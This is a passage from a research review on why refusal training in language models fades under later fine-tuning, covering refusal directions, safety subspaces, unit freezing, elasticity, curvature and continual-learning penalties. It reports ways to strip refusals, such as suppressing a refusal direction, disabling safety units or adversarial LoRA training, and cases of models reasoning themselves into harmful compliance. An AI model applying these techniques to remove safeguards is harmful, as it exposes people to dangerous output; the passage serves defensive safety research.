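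The result also held when the models were fine-tuned on school mathematics instead of general instructions. The refusal rate of a Llama-3-8B model with stock refusals fell from 60.6% to 16.2%, while the NEST version's fell from 67.7% to 34.2%.

Gains were smaller with direct preference optimization (DPO). A Mistral chat model trained with DPO on standard pairs of answers gave harmful answers to 0.06% of requests before fine-tuning on harmless data and 75.4% afterward. With NEST pairs, the rate after fine-tuning was 71.3%.

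One of the DPO experiments gives cleaner evidence that familiar wording matters. Zhang and colleagues had a model generate many answers to each harmful request, kept the safe ones, and varied only how they chose the preferred answer. After further training on harmless data, the harmful rate was 58.6% with the lowest-perplexity answers, 61.0% with randomly chosen answers, and 65.8% with the highest-perplexity answers. Random choice had looked best before the further training. The differences are modest, though, and across all their supervised fine-tuning experiments combined, perplexity correlated only weakly with the loss of safety (r = 0.28).

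Explaining a refusal also carries a risk that stock refusals avoid, because the explanation may teach the reader something harmful. One grader found somewhat specific harmful detail in 20.8% of all answers from the NEST version of Llama and 23.5% from the stock-refusal version. At a stricter threshold for detail, the NEST version had the higher rate, 5.2% compared with 4.0%. None of the answers that the grader counted as refusals contained such detail.

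### Depth and wording together

Zhang and colleagues also tested "deep" versions of all three kinds of answer, modelled on the recovery training of Qi and colleagues. After the extra harmless training, the deep versions had a higher harmful rate than the plain versions in eight of nine comparisons, though some gaps were small. On Llama-3-8B, deep NEST ended at 79.5%, against 60.6% for plain NEST. This suggests that shallowness is not the main cause of forgetting, since the deep versions should then have lasted better.

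The deep versions sometimes lost fewer points, which Zhang and colleagues count as better retention, but several started with few points to lose. For example, Llama-3-8B with deep stock refusals gave harmful answers to 77.4% of requests before the extra training and 82.0% afterwards.

The two teams' results are compatible if recovery training mainly helps a model that already refuses reliably. Qi and colleagues added it to a finished chat model, as did Bach and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues used it to teach base models to refuse, and showing a base model the start of a harmful answer may encourage it to write one. None of the teams varied only the starting model, so this explanation is a guess.

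None of this shows that reasoned refusals would survive an attacker. Zhang and colleagues continued training only on harmless data and left adversarial fine-tuning for later work. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports such an attack on models that had learned safe behaviour with the help of probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The attack used LoRA training on 400 conversations. When at least a fifth of these were harmful, every model scored between 0.66 and 0.87 on a harm scale from 0 to 1, including one with conventional refusal training. Training on harmless conversations alone removed the safety learned with probes. The experiment did not compare wordings of refusals, but it shows that changing how safety is taught doesn't necessarily make it last.

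### Imitation, reasoning and preference

A model can also reason about a request before deciding whether to refuse it. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of teaching base models to refuse. The first was plain supervised fine-tuning on safe answers. The second added written reasoning about whether the request was harmful. The third was ORPO, another form of preference optimization. In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of 2,000 deceptively worded harmful prompts that succeeded, and the second is the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts that the model refused.

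| Model | Plain fine-tuning | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% / 60% | 45% / 43% | 22% / 34% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44% / 36% | 39% / 1% | 3% / 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35% / 62% | 37% / 24% | 19% / 32% |

ORPO blocked the most attacks. Reasoning hardly helped on these prompts, but on a second set it cut the success rate of attacks on Llama from 34.3% to 6.7%. Reasoning also greatly reduced mistaken refusals. The comparison is not fully controlled, because ORPO needs pairs of answers and so had its own set of 11,179 prompts, while the other two methods shared a set of 20,000, of which only 4,000 concerned safety.

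To study how each model produced its refusals, Nguyen and colleagues also located its refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activity along which refused and answered requests differ. In Llama and Qwen, the separation between the two kinds of request peaked in the middle layers after plain fine-tuning or ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning. They then steered the models by adding a multiple of this direction to the internal activity while the models ran. No method achieved all they wanted, which was refusal that doesn't depend on a few components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct.

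The experiments tested steering and deceptive prompts but not further fine-tuning of the finished models, so they don't establish whether a refusal spread across more of the network is harder to train away. Steering temporarily changes a model's activations, not its weights, so resistance to steering may not carry over to training.

Reasoning can also lead a model to comply with a harmful request. In one example, the Llama model reasoned that a request for coded political disinformation was only creative writing, declared it safe and wrote the posts. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a related failure, in which models use reasoning to bypass their safety training after further training on harmless reasoning tasks. A model that decides by reasoning whether to refuse can thus stop refusing if its reasoning changes, even if it can still word a refusal.

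## How separable refusal is from general ability

A language model refuses requests using the same weights it uses to solve equations and write poems. Its refusals may depend heavily on features (patterns of internal activity that represent something the model has learned) that also serve its other abilities, or they may be fairly self-contained. Researchers call this sharing of features representation entanglement. Entanglement generally makes refusal easier to damage by accident but harder to remove on purpose.

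### Why overlap cuts both ways

When a new task shares features with refusal, training on that task also changes how the model refuses. Keeping those features separate protects refusal during continual learning, but it also lets an attacker remove refusal and keep everything else. If refusal shares features with general ability, removing it damages that ability too.

Suppose an arrow r of length 1 represents refusal, and another arrow a, also of length 1, represents a general ability. Their cosine, c, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Deleting refusal means deleting everything that lies along r, including any part of a that does. The remaining length of a is

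√(1 − c²)

If c is 0, the whole ability survives. If c is 0.8, the remaining length is √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6, so the attacker loses 40% of the ability.

Training that moves the model one unit along the ability direction a also moves it c units along the refusal direction r, which may accidentally strengthen or weaken refusal depending on the direction of the step. If c is 0.3, each step along a moves the model 30% as far along r, yet an attacker who deletes r shortens a by only about 5%. A modest overlap can therefore expose refusal to accidental damage without doing much to deter attackers. Real models use many directions at once, and a vector's length doesn't measure test performance, so the example illustrates the trade-off but can't predict its size.

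*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which refusal training accidentally damaged an existing ability. Models learned two related copying tasks, then learned to refuse one of them. After an imbalanced pretraining curriculum, the internal representations of the two tasks were nearly at right angles and stayed that way during refusal training. After a balanced curriculum, the cosine similarity between them started close to 1, and refusal training did more damage to the task the model was supposed to keep. The paper suggests monitoring the angle between the representations during fine-tuning as an early warning of side effects. Early exposure may help in a similar way, by giving the early material its own specialised features.

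### The refusal direction

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depended largely on a single direction in their internal activity, and that suppressing it reduced general ability only slightly. This is close to the example in which c is 0, and it weakens the case for relying on refusals to protect an open-weight model.

Stock refusals may be partly responsible. If every refusal in the training data starts with the same word, every example pushes the model's internal activity in much the same direction, as Labunets (2026) argues in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*. To measure how concentrated these pushes are, Labunets uses the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a set of vectors uses to a substantial degree. For the first words of the training refusals, it is

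stable rank = 1 / f_max

where f_max is the share of refusals that begin with the most common first word. If they all begin with "I", the stable rank is 1. If 16 first words are equally common, it is 16. Inside OLMo-2 1B, the small open model that Labunets studied, the activity associated with refusal had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3.

Labunets then trained versions of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with the refusals in each version starting with between 1 and 16 different words. It compared the versions when each refused about 60% of the time. With more varied openings, the refusal-related activity spread over more directions, and suppressing a single direction removed fewer refusals. The reasoned refusals described in the previous section also have more varied openings, so they might gain some of the same protection. But Labunets studied only one small model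 learning to refuse harmless questions, and did not test attacks on several directions at once. It also doubts that varied openings would be a complete defence.

Among the same model's published training stages, the base model had no working refusal direction, but one was present after supervised fine-tuning. Suppressing it removed more refusals in the versions that had also gone through preference optimization and reinforcement learning. The stages differed in both data and methods, so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

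### Several directions

Later work complicates the single-direction account. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including responses to hate speech, to incomplete questions, and to requests for things a model cannot do. Each kind had its own direction. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

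Yet strengthening any of the directions had much the same effect, making the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how they refused, such as whether they cited a policy or asked for missing information. Suppressing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. The single-direction account thus seems to fit safety refusals better than refusal in general.

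Safety refusals also have some internal structure. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 model to refuse disguised harmful requests. They found one dominant direction that governed refusal and several smaller ones linked to features such as role-playing and fictional framing. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes two other 2025 studies. One found families of directions that could each control refusal. The other found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model's internal activity may still mark a request as harmful after an attack has stopped the model from refusing.

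Many components of a model can contribute to a single refusal direction. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the refusal direction's effect in four open models to between 28% and 48% of the components that feed into it.

An attacker may have to suppress several directions instead of one to remove refusal, but this won't necessarily reduce the model's general ability much. The loss depends on how much those directions overlap with useful features. Deleting even ten directions would do little harm to ability if all of them were orthogonal to those features.

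### Refusal in reasoning models

Reasoning models provide better evidence that removing refusal reduces general ability. They write out a chain of thought before answering, so the decision to refuse can form at any point in it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open models. Three were distilled, meaning they learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output. The fourth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, was trained with reinforcement learning and learned to reason about written safety policies.

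For each of 1,946 prompts, the team generated five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers to the same prompt overall, so the reasoning helped determine whether the model refused. On prompts where the chain mattered most, the first sentence of a distilled Llama model's reasoning often decided the outcome, and two openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome emerged more gradually. The two models differ in both size and training, so the reason for this difference is unclear.

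When Yamaguchi and colleagues suppressed a refusal direction, all four models complied with more harmful requests, but less reliably than Arditi and colleagues had reported for chat models. On 24 prompts that every model had always refused, average harm scores rose to between 0.29 and 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model and the version of the intervention. Performance on harmless tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning typically fell by 5% to 30% of its starting value. Yamaguchi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that refusal and general ability are partly entangled. They also found that the refusal direction associated with the prompt had little in common with the one associated with the reasoning, which suggests that several directions contribute to refusal.

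These models were still far from secure. On a wider set of 487 prompts, the team counted a prompt as refused if its average harm score was below 0.4. By that measure, the models refused between 30% and 93% of prompts before the intervention and about 10% or fewer afterwards. Some of the apparent resistance came from the model failing to finish its reasoning. Under one version of the intervention, gpt-oss-20b left about 40% of its chains of thought unfinished, and the team scored these as harmless. Nearly all the answers it finished were harmful.

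The loss of ability has other possible explanations. One early mistake in a long chain of reasoning can spoil everything after it, so almost any disturbance might lower the scores. The team also compared its results with published ones for chat models and did not run both kinds of model side by side. A drop of up to 30% would matter to an attacker who needs a highly capable model, but probably not to one who only wants answers a weaker model could give.

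### Looking for safety in the weights

The refusal direction is in a model's activations, but several proposed defences against fine-tuning assume that safety is also located in an identifiable part of the weights. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* gives some support for this assumption, with evidence that three common methods of safety training only minimally change the weights of a model's feed-forward layers. If the change is small, a developer might be able to find and protect it.

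Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion weights. They subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its aligned version and found the directions in which the difference was largest. These directions span a candidate "safety subspace". Any later change to the weights, Δ, can then be split into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it:

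Δ = PΔ + (I − P)Δ

Here P keeps only the part of the change that lies inside the subspace, and I leaves the change as it is. If the subspace were specific to safety, harmful training should act mainly through the part inside it and useful training mainly through the part outside.

The chosen directions had more effect than random ones on both mathematics training and harmful training. The team trained one copy of each aligned model on mathematics and another on harmful examples, then kept only the part of each weight change that lay within the chosen directions. Keeping a quarter of the directions raised the smallest Qwen model's mathematics accuracy from 47% to 53%, compared with 50% for an equal number of random directions. After harmful training, the model's harm score on a scale from 1 to 5 rose from 1.55 to 1.80, compared with about 1.65 for random directions.

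The two effects were less even in Llama-2-7B. Keeping half of the directions gave the model a harm score of 2.61, compared with about 2.1 for random directions, while mathematics accuracy was almost the same either way. The candidate subspace may therefore contain something related to safety in that model.

Researchers trained models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples, then filtered the resulting change to try to remove the harm. In Llama-2-7B, filtering along the alignment directions worked no better than filtering along random directions. It reduced the harm score from 3.08 to 2.15, while random directions reduced it to between 2.09 and 2.15. Mathematics accuracy also fell in every case, from 30% to 25% or 26%, because filtering weakened the fine-tuning as a whole.

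Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for a safety subspace elsewhere in the weights by measuring how much the main directions of different training runs overlapped. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and, for two single directions, equals the square of their cosine. If alignment training and harmful training change the same safety mechanism in opposite ways, their changes should overlap strongly. But the changes from harmful training overlapped most with those from mathematics training. Those two runs shared a starting model and settings, which may explain some of the similarity. However, when the team used models trained only on safe answers, safety training and mathematics training overlapped most, and shared starting points can't explain that.

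### Whether the findings conflict

Safety can depend largely on one direction and still have no distinct subspace, because the experiments tested different claims. Suppressing the refusal direction shows that a particular change can stop a particular model from refusing. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether a fixed set of directions contains safety and little else, so that protecting those directions would preserve safety while the rest of the model learned. Protecting a direction that refusal depends on won't preserve refusal if fine-tuning disrupts something else refusal needs.

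Tests of the refusal direction measure what happens to abilities the model already has, while the weight experiments mostly measured how much new mathematics the model retained from fine-tuning. The team also checked general knowledge in two Qwen models, and those scores hardly changed under any of the filters. Safety can therefore be fairly easy to separate from what a model already knows, even when it is hard to separate from new learning.

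Ponkshe and colleagues also looked at activations. Harmful and harmless prompts produced activations with largely the same main directions, and the activations for two sets of harmful prompts sometimes resembled each other less than they resembled those for mathematics problems. This need not contradict the existence of a refusal direction, because two groups of activations can spread out along the same main directions and still be centered at different points along one of them. The finding does count against the stronger idea that models process harmful requests in a separate region of activation space.

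At least in chat models, an attacker can remove refusal with little effort, and developers cannot rely on protecting a small set of directions in the weights to preserve it.

### Freezing the components that carry safety

Alternatively, safety may depend on a few components of the network, such as particular neurons or attention heads (the parts that move information between words). Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier studies that traced safety in Llama models to 50 attention heads, attributed more than 90% of the causal effect to about 5% of neurons, or found that manipulating a single neuron was enough to bypass the safeguards. If so, a developer could freeze those components (leave them unchanged) while training the rest.

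Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, sorted the units of two Llama chat models by what the models lost without them. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, about 1.3% of units mattered only for safety, 13.3% only for general usefulness, and 14.8% for neither. The remaining 70% or so served both. Disabling the 1.3% raised the average attack success rate from 10% to 66%, while the average score on general tests fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%. An attacker can therefore do a great deal of damage to safety through a small set of units, even though most units serve both safety and usefulness.

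Li and Kim then fine-tuned both models on two sets of harmless instructions, with and without freezing. The table shows the share of harmful test requests that received a highly harmful answer.

| Model and data | Before | Ordinary training | Safety units and 6% of shared units frozen | Safety units and all shared units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, first set | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
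| Llama-2-7B-Chat, second set | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first set | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, second set | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |

(With Llama 3, limited computing power led Li and Kim to restrict freezing to the first 12 layers, so the two models did not receive quite the same treatment.)

Freezing prevented more than half the damage to Llama-2 on the first set, and less elsewhere. It did not noticeably reduce usefulness, although the frozen models trained twice as long to fit the new data equally well. The best results came from freezing all the shared units too, which in Llama-2 means about 72% of the network rather than a few critical components.

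Li and Kim argue that which units they freeze matters more than how much they freeze, because LoRA leaves all the original weights unchanged and still damaged safety more than full fine-tuning did. But LoRA's additions alter what the frozen weights produce, so the two kinds of freezing are not really comparable. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen units would test the claim more directly.

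Ponkshe and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which freezing safety-related parameters failed to keep models safe during fine-tuning. Li and Kim suggest that their method succeeded where a 2024 method by Wei and colleagues had not. They selected whole neurons, while earlier work had selected individual weights. Even if they are right, their results cover only harmless fine-tuning data. Like the constraint on opening tokens, freezing works only if the defender controls the fine-tuning.

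## Why later training pulls a model back

Freezing the parts of a model responsible for safe behaviour reduced the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data but didn't prevent it, and conflicting gradients explain only part of that damage. Models that stop refusing harmful requests usually move back towards how they behaved before safety training. Researchers have tried to explain this by the amount of data behind each behaviour, how similar the safe answers are to each other, the curvature of the loss, and the order in which the model learned the behaviours.

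### The model as a compressor

Predicting text and compressing it are the same task, and Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, build their explanation on this. A program can use a model's predictions to encode a text x in about

bits(x) = −Σ_t log₂ p(x_t | x<t)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token. A token with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 costs ten. Apart from a constant factor, this is the loss that training minimizes. A model of limited size can't give short codes to everything, so it favours the kind of text that makes up most of its training data.

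Ji and colleagues use the word elasticity for the tendency of a fine-tuned model to move back towards its pretrained behaviour when someone trains it further. Their theorem concerns a large pretraining set of size N_pre, a much smaller alignment set of size N_align, which teaches the model to behave well, and a still smaller amount of new data. As the new data grow, the model's compression of both older sets changes, and

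change on the alignment set / change on the pretraining set ≈ C · N_pre / N_align

The constant C depends on assumptions about how the data are distributed. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both springs, but the weak one stretches much further than the stiff one.

Suppose C is 1 and the pretraining set is 10,000 times larger than the alignment set. If training on the new data raises the model's loss on pretraining text by 0.00001 bits per token, it raises the loss on the alignment data by 0.1 bits per token. The total loss on a 20-token refusal then rises by two bits, which makes the refusal a quarter as likely. A pretraining passage of the same length becomes only about 0.014% less likely. This would explain why general ability hardly changes while refusals disappear.

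The theorem supports less than the comparison with springs suggests. It assumes the model is trained on all three sets together, so it doesn't account for the order of training. It also assumes that the new data are unrelated to the other two sets, and it gives the ratio of the two changes but not the size of either. Even the direction of the changes is unclear, because Ji and colleagues subtract the compression rate from a constant, so by their definition a higher value means better compression, but they interpret it as worse. The claim that further training harms the alignment set more therefore rests largely on their experiments.

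### Testing for elasticity

Ji and colleagues tested whether a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. They saved three checkpoints while fine-tuning each of three Llama base models, then trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones (backward) and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones (forward). Training loss was lower for the backward runs in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny. For Llama-2-7B trained on general instructions, typical losses were 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward. However, the backward runs started from checkpoints that had already had more training, and these may simply fit new answers more easily.

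In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, either safe conversation or positive film reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more good examples started higher, but fell faster and ended lower. The decline slowed after the first sharp drop, which they take as a sign that the models were nearing their pretrained behaviour. More good examples did not make the models hold out longer, as they should have if a larger alignment set acted as a stiffer spring.

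They repeated this with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. The larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later. More pretraining had the same effect in versions of the small model TinyLlama saved after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. On film reviews, the pattern also appeared with direct preference optimization and when the models learned negative reviews first and positive ones afterwards. Elasticity therefore doesn't seem to be specific to safety.

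Another possible explanation for these results is that larger models, which often learn from fewer examples, lose the earlier behaviour faster because they learn the opposite behaviour faster. All these tests used data that directly opposed the earlier training, so they don't show that harmless data would have the same effect.

### Why narrow answers rebound faster

Two alignment datasets of the same size can differ in how well their effects survive later training. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trace part of the difference to how varied the safe answers are. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the training text and lowers the probability of whatever else the model tends to write. If all the model's safe answers begin the same way, an update that makes one of them less likely makes all of them less likely.

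They divide the effect of each training step into a driving force, which depends on the new data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's present answers. In the simplest case, where training on one token doesn't affect similar tokens, the rebound force at a given position is

−S Σ_i a_i² + (1 − S) Σ_i b_i²

Here S is the probability that the model gives a safe answer, a_i is the probability of token i among its safe answers, and b_i is the same for its unsafe answers. A negative total pushes the model away from safety. Suppose S is 0.9 and the unsafe answers have 20 equally likely first words. If every safe answer starts with "I", the total is −0.9 + 0.005 = −0.895. If the safe answers also have 20 equally likely first words, the total is −0.045 + 0.005 = −0.04, so the push is about 22 times weaker.

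Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to answers in many styles. When they compared equally safe models, those trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster. This happened whether the later training used harmful answers or harmless instructions, so the result is directly relevant to accidental damage. It is also consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that models lose stock refusals faster. The experiments support the general pattern, but the team could not measure the two forces in models of this size.

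The formula also applies in reverse, so a model that nearly always misbehaves has a rebound force towards safety. When Huang and colleagues trained models on bad advice and then on good answers, the misbehaviour dropped within a few steps. Giordani (2025) suggests in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that such broad misbehaviour, which can follow training on insecure code, may itself be an erosion of earlier safety training.

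### How a harmless update bends towards safety

Dataset size doesn't explain why data unrelated to safety affects refusals at all. In a model with a billion weights, a random update overlaps very little with any small set of directions. If refusal depended on 100 directions, only about one ten-millionth of the update's squared length would lie along them.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this reassurance holds only for the first step. The gradient changes as the weights change, so a path that starts at right angles to the safety directions can curve towards them. An example with two weights shows how. Let x affect only the new task and s affect safety, and let the fine-tuning loss be

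L = −x + c·x·s

At the start, when both weights are 0, the gradient points entirely along x, so training doesn't change s. But the slope along s is c·x, so s starts to move once x has. After a short training time t, x has moved by about t and s by about −ct²/2. If c is 0.2, s has moved by about −0.1 after one unit of time and −0.4 after two.

For a full model, let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H the matrix of its second derivatives, which record how the gradient changes as the weights move. The weights then change by

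θ(t) − θ* = −t g + (t²/2) H g + terms of order t³

where θ* stands for the weights of the safety-trained model. The loss of safety depends on the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights alters the model's safe answers. For small changes,

safety loss ≈ ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ F (θ − θ*)

Springer and colleagues define an Alignment Instability Condition with three requirements:

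- F is large along a few directions and close to zero along the rest.
- The first gradient has almost no component along those few directions: ‖P g‖ ≤ ε, where P keeps only that component and ε is small.
- Curvature bends the path towards them: ‖F^½ P H g‖ ≥ γ, where γ is the strength of the bend.

If all three hold, movement into the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time. The safety loss grows with the square of that movement, which gives a fourth-power law:

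safety loss ≈ γ² t⁴ / 8

Doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16, so a model could seem stable for a while and then fail quickly.

The t⁴ law is less well established than the path's tendency to bend. The proof leaves an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. At t = 0.1, t³ is ten times t⁴. The result also applies only over a limited period, because the small first-order overlap ε dominates at the very beginning. Most importantly, the theorem assumes three requirements, and nobody has measured whether the third holds in a real language model.

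Springer and colleagues tested other parts of the account on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They found that F was concentrated in a few directions, which meets the first requirement. They then measured how much each finished weight change overlapped with those directions. With full fine-tuning, this overlap mostly separated harmful datasets from harmless ones, but with LoRA it did not. Because the measure uses only the finished change, it also can't show whether training entered the sensitive directions immediately or curved into them later.

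Training on harmless data did no measurable damage in some of Springer and colleagues' tests, although they call the degradation inevitable under their condition. On a harm scale from 1 to 5, the Llama model scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or school mathematics. The same mathematics data raised the Qwen model's score from 1.24 to 3.63. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) blame much of the damage on poor training settings. In their tests, up to 16% of responses were unsafe, and better choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps reduced that share.

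Measurements by Guo and colleagues partly support the geometric account. In their estimates of F, a single direction accounted for 49% of the curvature for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. But safety training had reduced the largest curvature for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, this curvature rose 11.2-fold in the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. The sharpness that makes refusals fragile may therefore develop partly during fine-tuning, whereas in the theorem the safety-trained model has it from the start.

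The second requirement may fail too. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the directions most affected by alignment also mattered for learning mathematics. If harmless tasks use the same directions as safety from the beginning, training on them can damage safety even if curvature plays no role.

### A direction that points back

In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026), Poppi and Lukas propose that fine-tuning returns a model towards an earlier state, whereas curvature could make a model unsafe without any such return. They argue that the long early phase of training sets a model's dominant behaviour and that later safety training moves it only a short way from there. Further fine-tuning then tends to move it back along what they call the reversion direction, which they define from the model's training history.

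These measurements are of the model's internal activity, not its weights. After the first harmless update, the cosine between the change in activity and the reversion direction was 0.429, and by step 20 it was 0.647. The share of the change lying along this direction is the square of the cosine, so it rose from about 18% to 42%. All 24 measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions, but that is a fairly easy standard to meet, since training rarely changes a model's activity evenly in all directions.

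Blocking the movement gives stronger evidence. When Poppi and Lukas prevented the model from moving along the reversion direction, harmfulness after fine-tuning was 8.5% instead of 19.0%, with little loss of performance on the new task. The cosine at step 100 was −0.211 instead of 0.648, so the intervention not only stopped the reversion but left the model moving slightly away from its earlier state. They don't claim that this is the only direction that matters for safety.

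A model can recover its old behaviour without recovering its old weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined models whose behaviour had been changed by building a steering direction into their weights. Fine-tuning could weaken the effect, and it changed the weights along the edited direction 2.9 times as much as along random ones. But the weight changes were nearly perpendicular to the change that would have undone the edit (average cosine 0.071). The old behaviour returned through different weight changes, so a defence that only checks whether the edited weights are intact would miss it.

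### Why the earlier state stays within reach

Later training can easily bring back a model's earlier behavior if safety training leaves most of the earlier learning in place. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how long such learning lasts. They trained small models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in several interchangeable ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of these expansions. The models soon stopped producing the omitted expansions but could still interpret them in context. That ability began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training.

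The two kinds of forgetting also responded differently to the learning rate η:

time to suppress the behaviour ∝ 1/η

time to lose the underlying representation ∝ 1/η²

Halving the learning rate doubles the time that fast forgetting takes and quadruples the time that slow forgetting takes. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow forgetting to random noise that accumulates in the weights. They found a similar gap between the two in a model that learned two languages and then trained on only one.

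The same persistence can help restore safety. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* finds that fine-tuned models keep the shape of their loss on harmful content, and concludes that safety moves to less influential parts of the weights instead of vanishing.

Huang and colleagues tested how much of the earlier training survives. They trained models towards a behaviour, reversed it until the models scored about the same as at the start, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first training had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. A model that seems to have returned to its starting point therefore still differs from one that was never trained towards the behaviour, and elasticity alone doesn't explain this difference.

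### What a developer should do differently

The accounts favour different remedies, although several of those in the table are inferences that their proponents have not tested.

| Explanation | What should help safety last | What should help little |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | Making safe behaviour a much larger share of all training data | Adding a few thousand safety examples after pretraining |
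| Rebound force | Varying the wording of safe answers | Adding more copies of a stock refusal |
| Curvature | Tracking the sensitive directions as they change during fine-tuning | Avoiding only the directions identified at the start |
| Reversion direction | Making the early state safer, or blocking movement back to it | Protecting directions without regard to training history |

On all four accounts, removing harmful examples from the fine-tuning data isn't enough. Elasticity and the reversion direction both suggest starting safety training earlier. Elasticity depends on how much data supports a behaviour, while the reversion account depends on when the model learned it. Developers could distinguish the two explanations by training two models on identical data, with the safety examples spread through pretraining in one and saved for the end in the other. The elasticity theorem doesn't depend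 on the order of the data, so it gives no reason to expect the models to differ.

Testing frequently during the first steps of fine-tuning would help isolate the effect of curvature. Doubling the training time should multiply the loss of safety by about 16 if the path starts at right angles to safety and then bends, but only by about four if the harmless task overlaps with safety from the start. The cosine of 0.429 after a single update favours an immediate overlap, but Poppi and Lukas measured activations and the curvature theory concerns weights, so comparing them requires measuring both in the same run.

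Another test would be to take a model that early training made safer than it is now, and train it on harmless, unrelated material such as arithmetic. Elasticity and the reversion direction predict that the model would become safer, while curvature gives no reason to expect improvement. The misbehaving models of Huang and colleagues recovered quickly, but they were trained on good answers, which could have taught them to behave better directly. Training them on arithmetic instead would rule out that explanation.

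## Protecting old behaviour during new training

Blocking a model's movement along the reversion direction roughly halved the harm from fine-tuning on harmless data. Continual learning, the study of how to train a model on successive tasks without losing its ability at earlier ones, has more general methods for preserving old behaviour. These methods penalize change, mix old data into the new, edit each training step, or leave out some of the new examples. Researchers developed most of them to protect skills and have only recently tried them on refusal.

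### Penalties on change

The simplest form of regularization is a penalty for moving the weights. Take a model with a single weight θ. The old behaviour works best at θ = 0, where training starts, and the new task works best at θ = 1. With a penalty of weight k, training minimizes

½(θ − 1)² + ½kθ²

The slope of this is (θ − 1) + kθ, which is zero at

θ = 1/(1 + k)

Without a penalty, the weight ends at 1 and the old behaviour is lost. With a penalty of strength k, the weight ends at 0.5 when k is 1 and at 0.1 when k is 9. No value of k works for both tasks, because a strong penalty protects the old behaviour only by stopping the model from learning the new one.

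A model with billions of weights may escape this bind, because the two tasks can depend on different weights. Plain anchoring penalizes the movement of all weights equally, as *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains, while elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017, penalizes some more than others:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ_i,old)²

Here F_i comes from the Fisher information and measures how much weight i matters to the earlier task, and λ sets the overall strength. Each weight therefore has its own k, equal to λF_i. Suppose the new task pulls two weights from 0 towards 1, with k values of 9 and 0.1. They end at 0.1 and about 0.91. This works well if the old behaviour depends mainly on the first weight and changing the second is enough for the new task.

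A KL penalty leaves the weights free and penalizes changes in the model's predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the old one:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ D_KL(θ, θ_old)

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compute the divergence penalty on the new training data. This takes little compute, but if those data are mathematics problems, the penalty measures only how the model's answers to such problems have changed, not how it now responds to harmful requests.

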